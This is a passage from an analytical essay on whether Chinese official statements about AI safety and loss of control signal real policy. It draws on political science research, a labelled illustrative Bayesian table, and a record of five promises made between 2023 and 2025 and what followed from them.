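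ChinaTalk covers what engineers and internet users say, which official documents leave out. But as a newsletter it needs readers, so it has a reason to favor a viral blog post over a drier technical standard that may matter more. ASPI, which the Australian government founded to study defense and strategy, tends to treat China as a security problem. That makes its analysts alert to concealment, but they could be slower to recognize a sincere effort to prevent accidents. Colville's work is more balanced than this might suggest, since he calls DeepSeek the most forthcoming of the Chinese laboratories.

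Trivium China sells advice on Chinese policy to businesses and investors, so it benefits if they expect more regulation, though Schaefer's forecasts may still be right.

Claims are more convincing when organizations with different aims agree on them. CAISI, which works for the US government, and Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid for an assessment, both found that DeepSeek's models were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

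### Do official words carry information?

Research on authoritarian communication gives reasons both to doubt official statements and to pay attention to them. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang studied Chinese college students who had received different amounts of political education. Students who had received more were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to believe that the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Huang concludes that propaganda can work by demonstrating the state's power, even when it persuades nobody.

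Huang's survey experiment in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* found that crude messages can lower people's opinion of the regime and still make them less willing to protest. A public assurance that AI is "controllable" could work similarly, by showing that the Party is in charge without conveying anything about the technology. This inference goes beyond Huang's results, which don't concern AI or detailed technical documents.

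Vague statements also carry little political risk. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, by Weiss and Allan Dafoe, tested how Chinese citizens reacted to statements about territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more when the government explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague and ultimately empty threats. If the same holds for AI, a leader risks little by promising to "forestall loss of control", while a promise to test every large model by a certain date would be easier to hold against the government.

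Even so, Wong (2026) found in *Forecasting the use of force* that vague language can predict action. Wong identified 19 phrases that imply unpleasant consequences and measured how often they appeared in 1,111 *People's Daily* articles about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022. When these phrases' share of the words was one percentage point higher, the odds of Chinese military escalation the next day were about 2.7 times as high.

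This is good evidence that official language carries some information about policy, but it applies only loosely to AI safety. The leadership takes a single position on Taiwan and can act on a threat within a day. A call for safer AI has to pass through several agencies with different interests, and its results may take years to appear.

### Why insincere words can matter

Official language also influences what officials do, because their budgets and careers can depend on how they respond to it. Ang (2023), in *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, used software to classify 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 by their wording. About 23% were "grey," or ambiguous about what officials could do. Another 20% were "black," clearly endorsing something, and 14% were "red," clearly forbidding something. The remaining 43% were mostly administrative notices. Excluding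 that 43%, about 60% of the directives were clear.

A red directive can directly affect an official's career. In 2011 the State Council limited the country's annual water consumption to 670 billion cubic meters. It divided this limit into quotas and made compliance part of officials' evaluations, so even officials who thought the limit was pointless had to respect it.

In 1979 the State Council issued a grey directive that neither endorsed nor banned rural collective enterprises, and told local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions. The enterprises succeeded, and after a 1984 directive endorsed them, their number jumped. Vague language on AI safety could likewise be the first stage of a policy that the leadership hasn't worked out yet.

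Local officials also seem to follow the central government more closely than they used to. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu find that central industrial policy became stronger and local compliance increased starting in 2013. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) find a similar shift toward central control in millions of policy documents, and conclude that it has reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

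So a sentence about AI safety that Xi's speechwriters added only to impress foreigners could still lead a city to open a safety institute or a university to hire an alignment researcher. But the results might not be very good. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford summary of research by Fang and colleagues, warns that policies driven by imitation or political incentives risk inefficiency and duplication. There is also no public sign that the central government evaluates officials on preventing loss of control of AI, as it did for water use.

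### Why costly acts tell more

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that preventing loss of control is a priority for the Chinese state and that it isn't. The observer then sees a new piece of evidence. If *a* is the probability of seeing it when safety is a priority, and *b* the probability when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that safety is a priority = a ÷ (a + b)

Officials are likely to give reassuring speeches whether or not safety is a priority, so a speech is weak evidence of policy. If safety isn't a priority, the government is much less likely to take a step that hurts its other interests, such as delaying a leading Chinese company's model until it passes a shutdown test. The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference.

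| What the observer sees | *a* | *b* | Probability that safety is a priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official statement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| A costly act for safety | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| A costly act that also serves another aim | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| No costly act, if all acts are public | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| No visible costly act, if half are secret | 0.75 | 0.95 | 44% |

Four independent statements would raise the probability about as much as one act that commits substantial resources. But Chinese officials often repeat the leader's phrases, so four speeches may provide little more evidence than one.

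An act's cost alone doesn't make it strong evidence. The draft export controls could lose Chinese AI companies foreign business, but they also protect valuable technology. In the table, an act like this is slightly weaker evidence than an ordinary speech.

The last two rows show the effect of secrecy. If every costly act were public, seeing none would lower the probability from 50% to 36%. If the state kept half of them secret, seeing none would lower the probability only to 44%.

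### Five promises and what followed

Another way to check official language is to look at whether past promises were kept. The table lists five promises made from 2023 to 2025 and what was publicly known about their results by early December 2026.

| Promise | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: the State Council plans to send a draft AI law to the legislature | No official draft | More than three years so far |
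| October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for more technology to prevent AI risks | TC260's first safety framework, which is voluntary | 11 months |
| July 2024: the Third Plenum calls for AI oversight systems | An article in the Cybersecurity Law on AI, with no detailed duties for companies | 15 months |
| April 2025: Xi asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | A voluntary guide to emergency response | 5 months |
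| July 2025: the World AI Conference's action plan calls for more investment in safety research | No dedicated funding program | 16 months so far |

Three of the five promises led to a new text within 15 months, but none is known to have produced a dedicated budget or a binding duty for AI developers. Xi's request has also been only partly fulfilled. In September 2026, more than 16 months after he made it, the state security minister was still calling for a platform to monitor AI risks.

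Even when action followed a promise, the promise may have mattered less than the timing suggests. TC260 might have written a safety framework without the 2023 initiative. The CAC issued its incident-reporting rules less than five months after Xi asked for emergency response, but the first draft dates from 2023, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*.

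The incident rules and the AI companion rule show that the CAC can turn proposals into binding duties. The companion rule took about four months from draft to final text, and the incident rules took about two years. Both address harms regulators could already describe, such as data breaches and chatbots that put children at risk. Officials may find it harder to write a rule against loss of control, which still has no established definition in Chinese.
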